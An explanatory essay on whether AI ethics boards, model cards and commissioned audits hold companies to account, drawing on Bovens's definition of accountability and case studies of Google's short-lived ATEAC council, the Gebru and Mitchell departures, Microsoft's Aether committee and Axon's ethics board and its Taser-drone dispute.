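# Ethics boards, model cards and self-commissioned audits: do they constrain AI companies?

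## What the three instruments are, and the charge against them

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies came under heavy public criticism in the second half of the 2010s, after reports of racial bias in software used by criminal courts, misuse of personal data, and AI work for the military. Many responded with statements of ethical principles. Of 36 prominent such documents in one analysis, two were from 2014 and sixteen from 2018, Ben Green reports in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of a computing journal. Companies also adopted ethics boards, model cards and commissioned audits, which promise some check on their own conduct.

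An ethics board is a group that a company sets up to review the ethics of its products. Its members may be employees, outside experts or both, and they usually only advise. Unlike the board of directors, which has legal authority over the company, an ethics board has only the powers the company gives it. Green names Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind (an AI laboratory that Google owns) and Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, as companies with ethics teams or advisory boards. At Microsoft, a committee called Aether advised the leadership on the challenges AI raises, while a separate Office of Responsible AI set the company's rules.

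A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. A model card is a short standard document in which the developer states the model's intended uses, test results and limits. For a major model, developers often publish a longer safety report, called a system card, which usually covers the company's own tests and safeguards. Customers, researchers, officials and anyone else can read these documents. A school choosing a chatbot, for example, could rule out a model whose developer advises against use by children.

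An audit compares how a product performs with how it is supposed to perform, and is one part of a wider process of accountability (Raji, Xu and colleagues, *Outsider Oversight*, 2022). In a commissioned audit, the company selects outside reviewers and admits them by contract, with or without pay. Facebook did this in 2018, when it engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar.

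### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in an organisation's conduct, which makes it hard to say whether a given company has any. In 2007 the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed a narrower meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the European Union. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

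Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone and still obtain redress for people. A consequence can be a fine, a veto, a resignation or a ruined reputation. Somebody other than the forum may impose it, as when a national audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Consequences must be possible, even if none follow in a given case, and that possibility separates being held to account from what Bovens calls the "non-committal provision of information".

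A model card does not meet this definition of accountability, because its readers cannot oblige the developer to answer follow-up questions. Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite, since a forum needs information, but publishing a document does not by itself create a forum.

Advice also falls short of accountability because it comes before a decision. Bovens puts consultation and participation in a separate category for this reason, since accountability mostly concerns conduct after the fact. A company that asks its ethics board for an opinion, but doesn't owe the board an explanation of what it then did, has only consulted it.

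Commissioned audits come closer to accountability. The auditor asks questions and reaches a judgement, and Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit. The doubtful element is the last one, consequences. If only the company reads the report, it faces only the consequences it chooses to impose on itself. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct" as part of accountability. Somebody has to build those capabilities before a bad report arrives.

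Constraint, a stricter test, is the power of a review to change, delay or stop what the company would otherwise do. It resembles Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power as the ability to get others to do something they would not otherwise do. Either accountability or constraint can exist without the other. Newspapers may hold a company to account for a harmful product without having delayed its launch, and a committee of employees with a veto may block a product without explaining its decision to anyone outside the company.

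### Internal, commissioned and adversarial audits

An internal audit is a review by the company's own staff. In a commissioned audit, the company chooses outside reviewers and gives them access. In an adversarial audit, reviewers test a product from the outside and need neither the company's consent nor a contract with it. They are typically academics, journalists or campaigners.

Adversarial auditors have found problems that official testers missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition software for years, but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after Gender Shades, an audit by the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League. By 2019 it was clear that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues cite the episode as a failure of official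 auditing. But adversarial auditors choose their own targets and work without protection, and *AI auditing* (2024) warns that they can face corporate retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish.

Companies often call an audit they commissioned "third-party", which suggests more independence than the contract allows. Researchers also disagree about the terms. An outsider hired by the company is an "external" auditor in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a "second-party" auditor in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) and an "internal" auditor in *AI auditing*, which counts anyone under contract with the target as internal. The first two reserve "third-party" for reviewers the company has not hired. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has "third-party assessment" in its subtitle but also an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" models, so its use of the phrase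 does not rule out payment by the audited company. Raji and colleagues sensibly conclude that one should look at the arrangement rather than the label.

Some reviewers say they are not auditors. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people took it for an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR replied that it had audited neither model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and said this did not amount to meaningful oversight.

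### The charge as an argument

Critics of the three instruments differ in tone, but most of them rely on some version of the following argument.

1. The company designs the instrument. It picks the members of the ethics board, the tests that go into the model card and the scope of the audit.
2. The company pays for the work, or rewards it in some other way, for instance with access.
3. The company controls the evidence that reviewers see.
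4. The company interprets the result and decides how much of it to publish.
5. A finding against the company's interests is therefore unlikely to appear.
6. If one does appear, nothing obliges the company to act on it.
7. Outsiders therefore cannot count on the instrument to constrain the company, although the company can point to it as proof of good conduct.

Steps 1 to 4 describe an arrangement, and anyone with the contract or the board's charter can check them. Step 5 predicts how people behave within that arrangement, so it needs evidence. Step 6 is also about rules, but it adds a separate point, because even an honest, fully public audit doesn't constrain a company that may ignore its findings.

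There is some evidence for each of the early steps. On design, Raji and colleagues report criticism of Twitter and Facebook for concentrating their internal reviews on fairness, which is comparatively easy to measure, and neglecting privacy, misinformation and whether a product works at all. On payment, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) considers a large platform that hires one firm to audit both its accounts and its algorithms, and asks whether PwC or EY would hesitate before publishing a negative report on Meta or Google. This is a question about incentives, not yet a finding. On interpretation, the face recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate" across demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The legal actions against Clearview concerned how it had obtained its pictures of people's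 faces, which no accuracy score could measure.

Liz O'Sullivan, who left the AI company Clarifai over its part in a Pentagon project, states the sixth step most plainly. In KQED's 2019 news report *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, she objected to oversight with "no ability or authority to restrict or restrain company behavior" and said that companies seemed to set it up for the publicity.

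A harsher version of the charge adds a claim about motive. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a blog essay, argues that technology companies typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project while refusing any change that would slow development or cost money. Some may, but motives are hard to observe, and the seven-step argument does not depend on them, because a well-meaning company with a powerless ethics board gets the same result as a cynical one. The term "ethics washing" means using ethics language or bodies to look responsible or head off regulation without changing conduct. Some writers define it by what the company intends, and others by the gap between what it advertises and what it does, which is usually the only one of the two that outsiders can check.

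### Where the charge comes from

Much of this is older than the AI industry. In the 1990s, Michael Power of the London School of Economics published *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, which described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as the practice spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He argued that auditors often inspect an organisation's systems of control, meaning its records and procedures, instead of the activity those systems are supposed to control. Organisations then learn to produce records that will pass an audit, and an activity can become easier to audit without improving. Audits have kept spreading despite such criticism, and one common explanation is that they lend legitimacy to those who undergo them.

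The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded after the United States outlawed discrimination at work. The statutes were general, so employers had room to decide what compliance looked like, and they created policies, offices and grievance procedures. In her book *Working Law* (2016), which *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) reviews, Edelman found that these practices appeared to prohibit discrimination but did little to change it. Judges who repeatedly saw these procedures began to treat their existence as evidence of compliance, so managers' ideas of what the law required became part of legal doctrine. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", and *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) gives it as a reason why civil rights law may do little to reduce inequality at work.

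Edelman's theory, unlike Power's, explains how an empty structure can do damage by lowering the standard that outsiders apply. She linked this process to vague law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries, such as lawyers, who interpret the law for companies. Vague law and a lack of clear outcome measures are both common in AI ethics. But her work does not show that every symbolic structure stays symbolic, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* leaves open under what conditions one might become effective.

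Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, applied the criticism to AI in 2018. His *Ethics as an escape from regulation* credits the word "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner argued that companies and governments were using ethics as a soft alternative to law, so that it had become "the new 'industry self-regulation.'" His example was a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for that. Wagner was equally critical of the European Commission's plan to derive voluntary AI guidelines from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because it would turn rights that people could already claim in law into aspirations.

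Wagner did not want to abandon ethics, and he listed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously. Its owners should involve the people it affects early and regularly, provide for independent outside oversight, and explain how they reach decisions. They should also justify their choice of values, never let ethics substitute for human rights, and state what happens when their commitments conflict with the law. The list was demanding for 2018, but it does not explicitly require that the overseer be able to stop a product.

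### What defenders reply

The best-known reply is *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020). She accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but warns against the opposite error of "ethics bashing", which trivialises ethics and moral philosophy by treating them as nothing more than ethics boards and self-governance schemes. Critics who set ethics against law or justice forget that they are making moral claims themselves. Whether a company's ethics council improves its decisions and whether a company should sell face recognition at all are both moral questions.

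This is a defence of moral inquiry more than of corporate ethics boards. In the longer version, published in *Technology Ethics in Action*, Bietti concludes that many internal efforts "largely remain a façade". She argues that as long as a company funds the inquiry and makes the final decision, the work will mainly serve the company, and may also persuade the public that a disputed practice has become acceptable. She points out that IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not because of its internal ethics process. She allows for exceptions, and welcomes self-regulation where a public agency could not regulate effectively. Bietti and Wagner disagree less than the phrase "ethics bashing" suggests, since both want to rescue ethics from corporate misuse.

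A more practical defence is that internal auditors have better access. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) notes that they can see, or at least request, any information they need for a thorough audit, but grants that they may have a conflict of interest about exposing weaknesses. An outsider who can only type questions into a finished product will learn little about the data behind it or the versions the company rejected. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) doubts that reviews without adequate access should be called audits. But it also counts work by outside contractors as self-assessment when there are no robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. Access and independence tend to conflict because the company usually grants the access.

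Defenders can also point to the company's own interest. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whom Google had appointed to its short-lived advisory council, told KQED that large technology companies worry about liability and need to show that they tried to build their products properly. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the ethics initiatives "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but added that the chief executive still decides which suggestions to adopt and that implementation would show whether the initiatives worked. Fear of liability gives companies a reason to look into problems, but less reason to publish them, since a published finding may end up in a lawsuit.

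This dispute can't be settled in general, because so much depends on how a company sets up each review. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields, and found that their designs differ widely. Their comparison and the argument above suggest four questions to ask about any ethics board, model card or audit.

- Who selects and pays the reviewer? Payment by the audited company is common outside AI too, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* lists possible safeguards, among them a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and selection of the auditor by government.
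- What evidence can the reviewer demand? Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed had some means of access to confidential information, whereas outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get any.
- Who decides what is published? A reviewer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may know a great deal and be unable to tell anyone.
- What must follow a bad finding? The answer might be a delayed launch, a report to a regulator or a public explanation from the company. If the answer is "nothing", the review can still inform the company, but it cannot constrain it.

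## Google: an outside council that lasted nine days, and the ethics staff inside

Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI for analysing US military drone footage. On 26 March 2019 it announced that a group of outsiders, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), would advise it on applying the principles. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Kent Walker, then Google's chief legal officer, said the council would consider some of the hardest questions the principles raised, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning.

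Four of the council's eight members were academic researchers in technical or economic fields: Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-processing researcher De Kai and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. The others were the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns, Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Members were unpaid and would meet four times in 2019. Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Walker told a conference that the council could not veto projects but that its reports "will help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

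### The protest over Kay Coles James

Critics immediately objected to Gibbens, because Maven had also involved drones, and to James, because of her positions on gay and transgender rights and her think tank's record on climate change. Acquisti resigned within days, saying that the council was not the right forum for him to work on fairness and inclusion. Fortune (2019) reported that on 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. In an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, they also argued that AI's harms tend to follow old patterns of discrimination, so people from vulnerable groups should be at the centre of decisions about it.

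About 2,500 employees signed the petition. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". The organisers claimed credit in a tweet quoted by Common Dreams (2019).

James gave her side in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019). She rejected the employees' description of her as a bigot and accused Google of giving in to a "rage mob". She wrote that the other members had lost the chance to question her about her views and that she had lost the chance to understand theirs. Bryson, who calls herself a liberal, was also angry at Google. In a tweet quoted in the BBC's *Google's ethics board shut down*, she said she had assumed that the company had some process for making or explaining such decisions, and that the people who had called her naive were right.

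### What the council could have done

Google could have settled the dispute over membership by replacing James, but the council's powers would have stayed the same. The best evidence of how it might have used them comes from Bryson, who says in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the members would have spent their whole first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition. She intended to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as their posture, their laughter or how they move a pen on a tablet. A good question at that stage can improve a policy, and Bryson believed everyone would be less safe without the council.

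She also objected to the label "ethics board". She argued that Google wanted advisers who knew things its own staff did not, and never meant them to have executive control. This is a fair defence of the council as a source of advice, but Google had advertised it as more than that. Walker said the council's reports would help determine whether projects broke the company's principles, which is a judgement about conduct. Yet Google did not promise to answer those reports and would have written the public summary itself, so in Bovens's terms this was consultation.

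In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said an ethics council must have the authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of products that engineers revise continually. Raicu and Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticised Google for not publishing its criteria for choosing members, which made it harder to defend any particular choice.

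Publicity would have been the members' only way to put pressure on Google. Google encouraged them to share general lessons from their work, and any of them could resign in public, as Acquisti did. But each member could resign only once, and a member bound by confidentiality could say little about the reasons.

The employees had no formal role in the review either, but they ended the council in nine days and had already pushed Google out of Maven. Their petition did not stop a product, and nobody had yet asked the council to review one. Google responded to their pressure, but such pressure depends on what employees happen to know and care about.

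### An audit before release

Google already vetted AI projects internally. Walker said in 2019 that the company had held back face recognition technology because it could be misused, and had released a lip-reading system after deciding that its benefits outweighed the risk of surveillance. Outsiders had only his account of how Google reached either decision.

In January 2020, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji, Smart and colleagues, described a more systematic procedure for a company to audit its own AI before release. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. They argued that employees have better access than outside auditors and can examine a product while there is still time to change or abandon it, whereas outside auditors usually arrive after it has harmed people. The procedure was modeled on practices in aviation and medicine. US law, for example, requires makers of medical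 devices to keep a file showing how they identified and reduced risks at each stage of design.

Their procedure has five stages. To illustrate it, they invented a consultancy with two clients. One client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could affect and which of the company's principles apply. A review board with varied backgrounds considers the proposal, and the auditors write an assessment of its social impact.
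2. Mapping: they identify everyone involved in building the product, interview key people and begin a list of possible failures. A false alarm from the child abuse software could separate a family, while a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth could fail customers whose expressions differ from those in its training data, including some autistic people.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents the product team should have produced, including a model card and a "datasheet" describing the data. If documents are missing, the auditors may require the team to write them. For the photo booth, the datasheet shows that only about 22% of the faces in the training data belong to people over 46.
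4. Testing: they try to make the product fail, concentrating on the dangers already on the list. They then rank each risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan of repairs with the engineers. The photo booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The company might delay or cancel the child abuse software.

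The company's leaders receive the final report and a file that someone could later use to reconstruct the main decisions. The procedure is a strong answer to the complaint that internal ethics work consists of vague principles, because it sets out what people must do and in what order, and leaves a record if they don't do it.

The paper is much weaker on auditors' authority. They may "inform" a decision to abandon a product, but the company's leaders make that decision. The paper leaves open how a company should choose which products to audit, and says nobody has settled how unequal a model's performance may be before it fails. Both examples are hypothetical, so they cannot show whether a real company would cancel a profitable product. The paper also acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, warns that audits can become "acts of reputation management",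 and describes internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks.

### Gebru and Mitchell leave Google

Two of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, jointly led Google's Ethical AI team and had helped create model cards. By the end of February 2021, neither worked at Google.

Gebru's departure followed a dispute over a research paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She had written it with colleagues and outside academics. About a week before Thanksgiving in 2020, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Both sides agree that Google gave this order, but they dispute almost everything else about it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published an email from each side.

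Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division, wrote that the authors had shared the paper for review one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru demanded the names of everyone consulted and their exact feedback, and said that otherwise she would agree on an end date and leave. Google accepted this as her resignation.

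Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked for updates. She had also sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. A manager could only read her the objections from a confidential document and would not say who had written them. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had answered with a six-page document and received another order to withdraw the paper. She says Google fired her, and that she learned of it from members of her own team.

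Some of the seemingly conflicting claims are compatible. Gebru could have announced the paper months earlier and still submitted the text late, and she could have threatened to resign and then lost her job before choosing a date to leave. Dean's complaint about missing research may also have had some merit, though a journal reviewer would normally send such criticism to the authors and let them revise.

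By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called the episode "unprecedented research censorship". Employees had earlier forced Google to close an advisory council, but they did not get Gebru, the joint leader of its ethics team, her job back.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had been searching her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts can be true here too, because collecting evidence against an employer may well break its security rules.

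The dispute with Gebru was over a publication, and it shows that Google controlled what its ethics staff could say in public, even about a general class of technology. It does not show that Google overruled an audit of a product. Gebru also said that public relations and policy staff had watered down her team's earlier results. She wanted outside oversight, protection for whistleblowers and more independent research, and warned that without them, ethics researchers at companies do what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work. She did not conclude that companies should have no ethics researchers.

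### What ethics workers told researchers

Two dismissals at one company could be exceptional. To look more broadly, Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), mostly current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning outside ethics. The researchers also observed talks and conferences for about 40 hours. One researcher, Andrew Smart, worked at Google and was a joint first author of the internal audit procedure.

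The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore overrepresent people with a grievance, and it may leave out those with the most damaging stories because they were the least free to talk. We can't use the study to estimate what share of ethics reviews succeed, but it is good evidence of how they fail.

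Product teams were rarely openly hostile and usually said they wanted to help, but the ethics workers could seldom require them to do anything, and managers saw no benefit in supporting a delay. A former ethics worker, whom the researchers call Morgan, said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when it got in the way of a launch. Teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model, when major changes were expensive. Ethics workers had to rely on persuasion. One very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product".

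Incentives also worked against them, because companies judged teams by measures such as revenue or monthly users, and people could rarely prove that a fairer model improved those numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Some engineers feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate, although one interviewee said this did not happen in practice.

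Frequent reorganisations then broke up the personal relationships that persuasion depended on. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues also asked product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their employer. One of the six who replied had. The sample is tiny, but the result reflects poorly on companies that advertise such teams.

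Without formal authority, ethics staff took a personal risk when they raised concerns. One man left the company where he had started the ethics programme because he expected that, if something went wrong near a launch, he would have to become a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Gebru.

A small minority, however, said their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any product classed as a "sensitive use". They mostly liked this system. In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali gives bail and sentencing as examples of sensitive uses. She favours such formal reviews, though she warns that teams may just tick the boxes. Requiring approval early in development would address two of the main problems raised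 in the interviews, late consultation and lack of authority.

### Microsoft's claim that advice stopped sales

The best-known evidence that an advisory body can constrain a company comes from Microsoft. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead the Aether committee, said at a conference in April 2018 that the company had given up "significant sales" because of the committee's advice. In other contracts it had restricted how customers could use the technology, for instance by banning face recognition.

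If this is accurate, Aether constrained Microsoft without having a veto, because the company's leaders followed its advice and gave up sales. But Horvitz did not identify the customers or the amounts, so outsiders could not check how large the sales were or whether Microsoft had other reasons to refuse them. A company that wanted credit for such decisions could let an outside reviewer see the contracts in confidence.

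In March 2023, during wider job cuts, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules. Written rules can survive such a cut, but Ali's interviews suggest that much of the practical work depends on people who know the product teams.

### Would the company miss it?

Organisation theory can help distinguish a serious ethics office from a symbolic one. In 1971 David Hickson and colleagues proposed that a department has power inside an organisation if it copes with uncertainty for other departments, if nobody else can easily do its work, and if its work is so central that the organisation would soon be in difficulty without it. Scholars have used this theory to draw up questions that an investigator could ask about an AI ethics office: whether projects must have its approval,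 whether it has ever refused, who can dismiss its members, and whether they may criticise the company in public.

ATEAC was not central to Google's work. No product depended on its approval, and Google closed it before its first meeting. The Ethical AI team was more central. Gebru said that other teams inundated it with requests and that some senior managers in the cloud business respected its advice, so parts of Google evidently found it useful. Its expertise was also hard to replace. But its leaders could not publish without permission, and Google could dismiss them.

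The centrality test has a difficulty. An ethics office that often delays launches is doing its job, yet closing it would make the company faster, at least for a while. Closing it will hurt the company only if someone else penalizes the company for doing so, such as a regulator, a large customer or employees who are hard to replace. Google's employees put this kind of pressure on the company over Maven, but failed to do so over Gebru.

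Google also controls the standard for its internal reviews. Under the 2020 procedure, auditors check a product against the company's own principles. In February 2025, Google removed its list of uses it had promised not to pursue, including weapons, from those principles. An auditor who followed all five stages could have rejected a weapons project in 2020 and found no breach in the same project five years later.

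## Axon: an ethics board that was followed once and then bypassed

Axon, an Arizona company, makes the Taser, an electric shock weapon, and is the largest producer of police body cameras in the United States. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts. The board worked for four years and reviewed Axon's products, so it is a much better test of how far outside advice can influence a company than Google's council, which Google closed before its first meeting.

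By June 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, law, policing and civil rights, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members, who then suggested and approved others. Each could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some refused the money or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, towards staffing the board and preparing the report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

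Axon promised to let the board discuss any new AI application or police technology that carried substantial ethical risks before launching it. It also promised to describe the data behind its algorithms and the ways people might misuse them. The members reported that Axon had answered every request for information. In return, they signed non-disclosure agreements that let them discuss a product with outsiders only after Axon had made it public and required them to keep quiet about any product Axon abandoned.

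Axon did not promise to follow the board's advice. The board's purpose was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products". But board members could publish reports, and in the first one they asked Axon to respond publicly. This came closer to accountability than anything Google had offered its council.

Many civil rights groups distrusted the board from the start. Axon invited people from civil liberties and racial justice organisations to join, but most declined, some because of the non-disclosure agreements. In an April 2018 open letter, about 40 groups told the board that it would have no legitimacy unless it put people from heavily policed communities at the centre of its work. They also called live face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical.

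### The advice on face recognition

The board examined three uses of face recognition that its members thought relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and finding people on a local "most wanted" list. All three turned out to be complicated. For example, asking for the driver's consent offers little protection if people don't feel free to refuse a police officer.

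In its 2019 report, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras. At a minimum, it would have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups. The board also wanted evidence of real benefits, and an open democratic process before any jurisdiction adopted it.

Axon accepted the main recommendation. Rick Smith, its founder and chief executive, said the company would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", in a statement quoted by Complex. This promise was narrower than the board's request, which was for Axon to stop developing face matching products altogether, including for its online evidence system.

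Axon also gave up less than it appeared to by rejecting face matching. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding the feature to a product, and camera batteries could not have supported continuous scanning through an officer's shift. Still, some police agencies wanted face matching, and Axon kept it off its cameras for six years, longer than the board existed.

A less famous case may be better evidence of constraint, because Axon withdrew something it had already built. Axon Citizen is a service that lets the public send evidence to the police. In 2020 the board reviewed a feature of the service that collected material from social media and web pages. Members worried about privacy, faked videos and over-policing. Axon disconnected the feature in response, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

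### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, its plan to develop a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by nine former board members and the Policing Project, describes more than a year of deliberation. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead. The board therefore considered using the device to replace gunfire when an officer could not safely approach, which was the use it found most persuasive.

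The board then designed a pilot with the best safeguards its members could devise. A human would decide on every shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it was lawful. Local legislators would have to authorise the drones, and Axon could disable them if a police force misused them.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming that Axon would adopt every safeguard. The minority thought the drones could prevent many of the more than 1,000 fatal police shootings in the United States each year. The majority accepted that Axon was willing to add safeguards but doubted that the police would follow them. The country has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and some hire officers whom other agencies fired for misconduct.

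Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Axon proposed to install them in schools, where remote operators would fly them using surveillance cameras. The board had never evaluated this use. Axon told the members about the plan shortly before the announcement, and Friedman says he "begged Rick not to go public", according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Smith argued that the idea could save lives and belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

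Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were only advisers, and that Axon had rejected their advice before. But they could not accept that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them, and had done so to promote the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years. Axon announced that it was pausing the project.

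### What made Axon pause

The board's advice alone did not stop Axon from going ahead. The effect of the resignations is harder to separate from that of the publicity, partly because accounts differ on the order of events. In the Associated Press story *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, carried by Fronteras Desk, Axon halted the plan after the resignations. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that Axon was pulling the plan but that this "wasn't enough" for the members who resigned.

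The first order seems more likely. The resigning members described the drones as a current plan, and Friedman and colleagues recall that Axon spent the days after its announcement promoting the idea in the media, despite the criticism. Smith credited the public discussion with giving Axon a "deeper appreciation" of the issues. But the resignations were a large part of that discussion, because the public learned from them that most of Axon's own advisers had rejected even a much more cautious version of the project. The protest would have carried less weight without the year of work and the recorded vote.

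Axon resumed the project after the pause. By January 2023 Smith was trying to win over teachers, policymakers and the public. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, and in September it told The Markup that it was still exploring armed drones but had none for sale. The resignations had delayed the project somewhat, but they had also removed the people best placed to object when it resumed.

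Some of The Markup's interviewees saw ethics boards as an imperfect substitute for regulation. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had sat on the board, said that ethics was good but that "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who had worked with the board, found it "very problematic" to rely on companies to set up boards to address the harms of their own products.

### The successor council and the Edmonton trial

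In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. It calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president led it when The Markup investigated a year later. The reporters found no operating principles or public reports for the council on Axon's website, and the old board's recommendations were no longer there. Axon has since published annual reports. The 2024 edition, renamed the "Responsible Innovation Report", also covers the work of Axon's own Community Impact Team.

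The council improves on the old board in one respect, its membership. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists a mother who lost her son to gun violence and two men who have been in prison, alongside academics and community leaders from the United States and Britain. This partly meets what the civil rights groups demanded in 2018. But the council shares its "insights" on only a limited number of early-stage products a year.

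Axon returned to face recognition on 2 December 2025, when it and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial. About 50 officers would wear cameras that compared faces with two watch lists. One list had 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and the other had 724 people with serious warrants. The officers would not learn of matches during the trial, because trained staff would review them later, according to an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado.

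In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argued that the technology had become much more accurate and the rules for its use clearer. Parts of the design follow the old board's thinking. The system discards faces that do not resemble anyone on the list, and Axon tunes it to avoid false matches even if it then misses some people.

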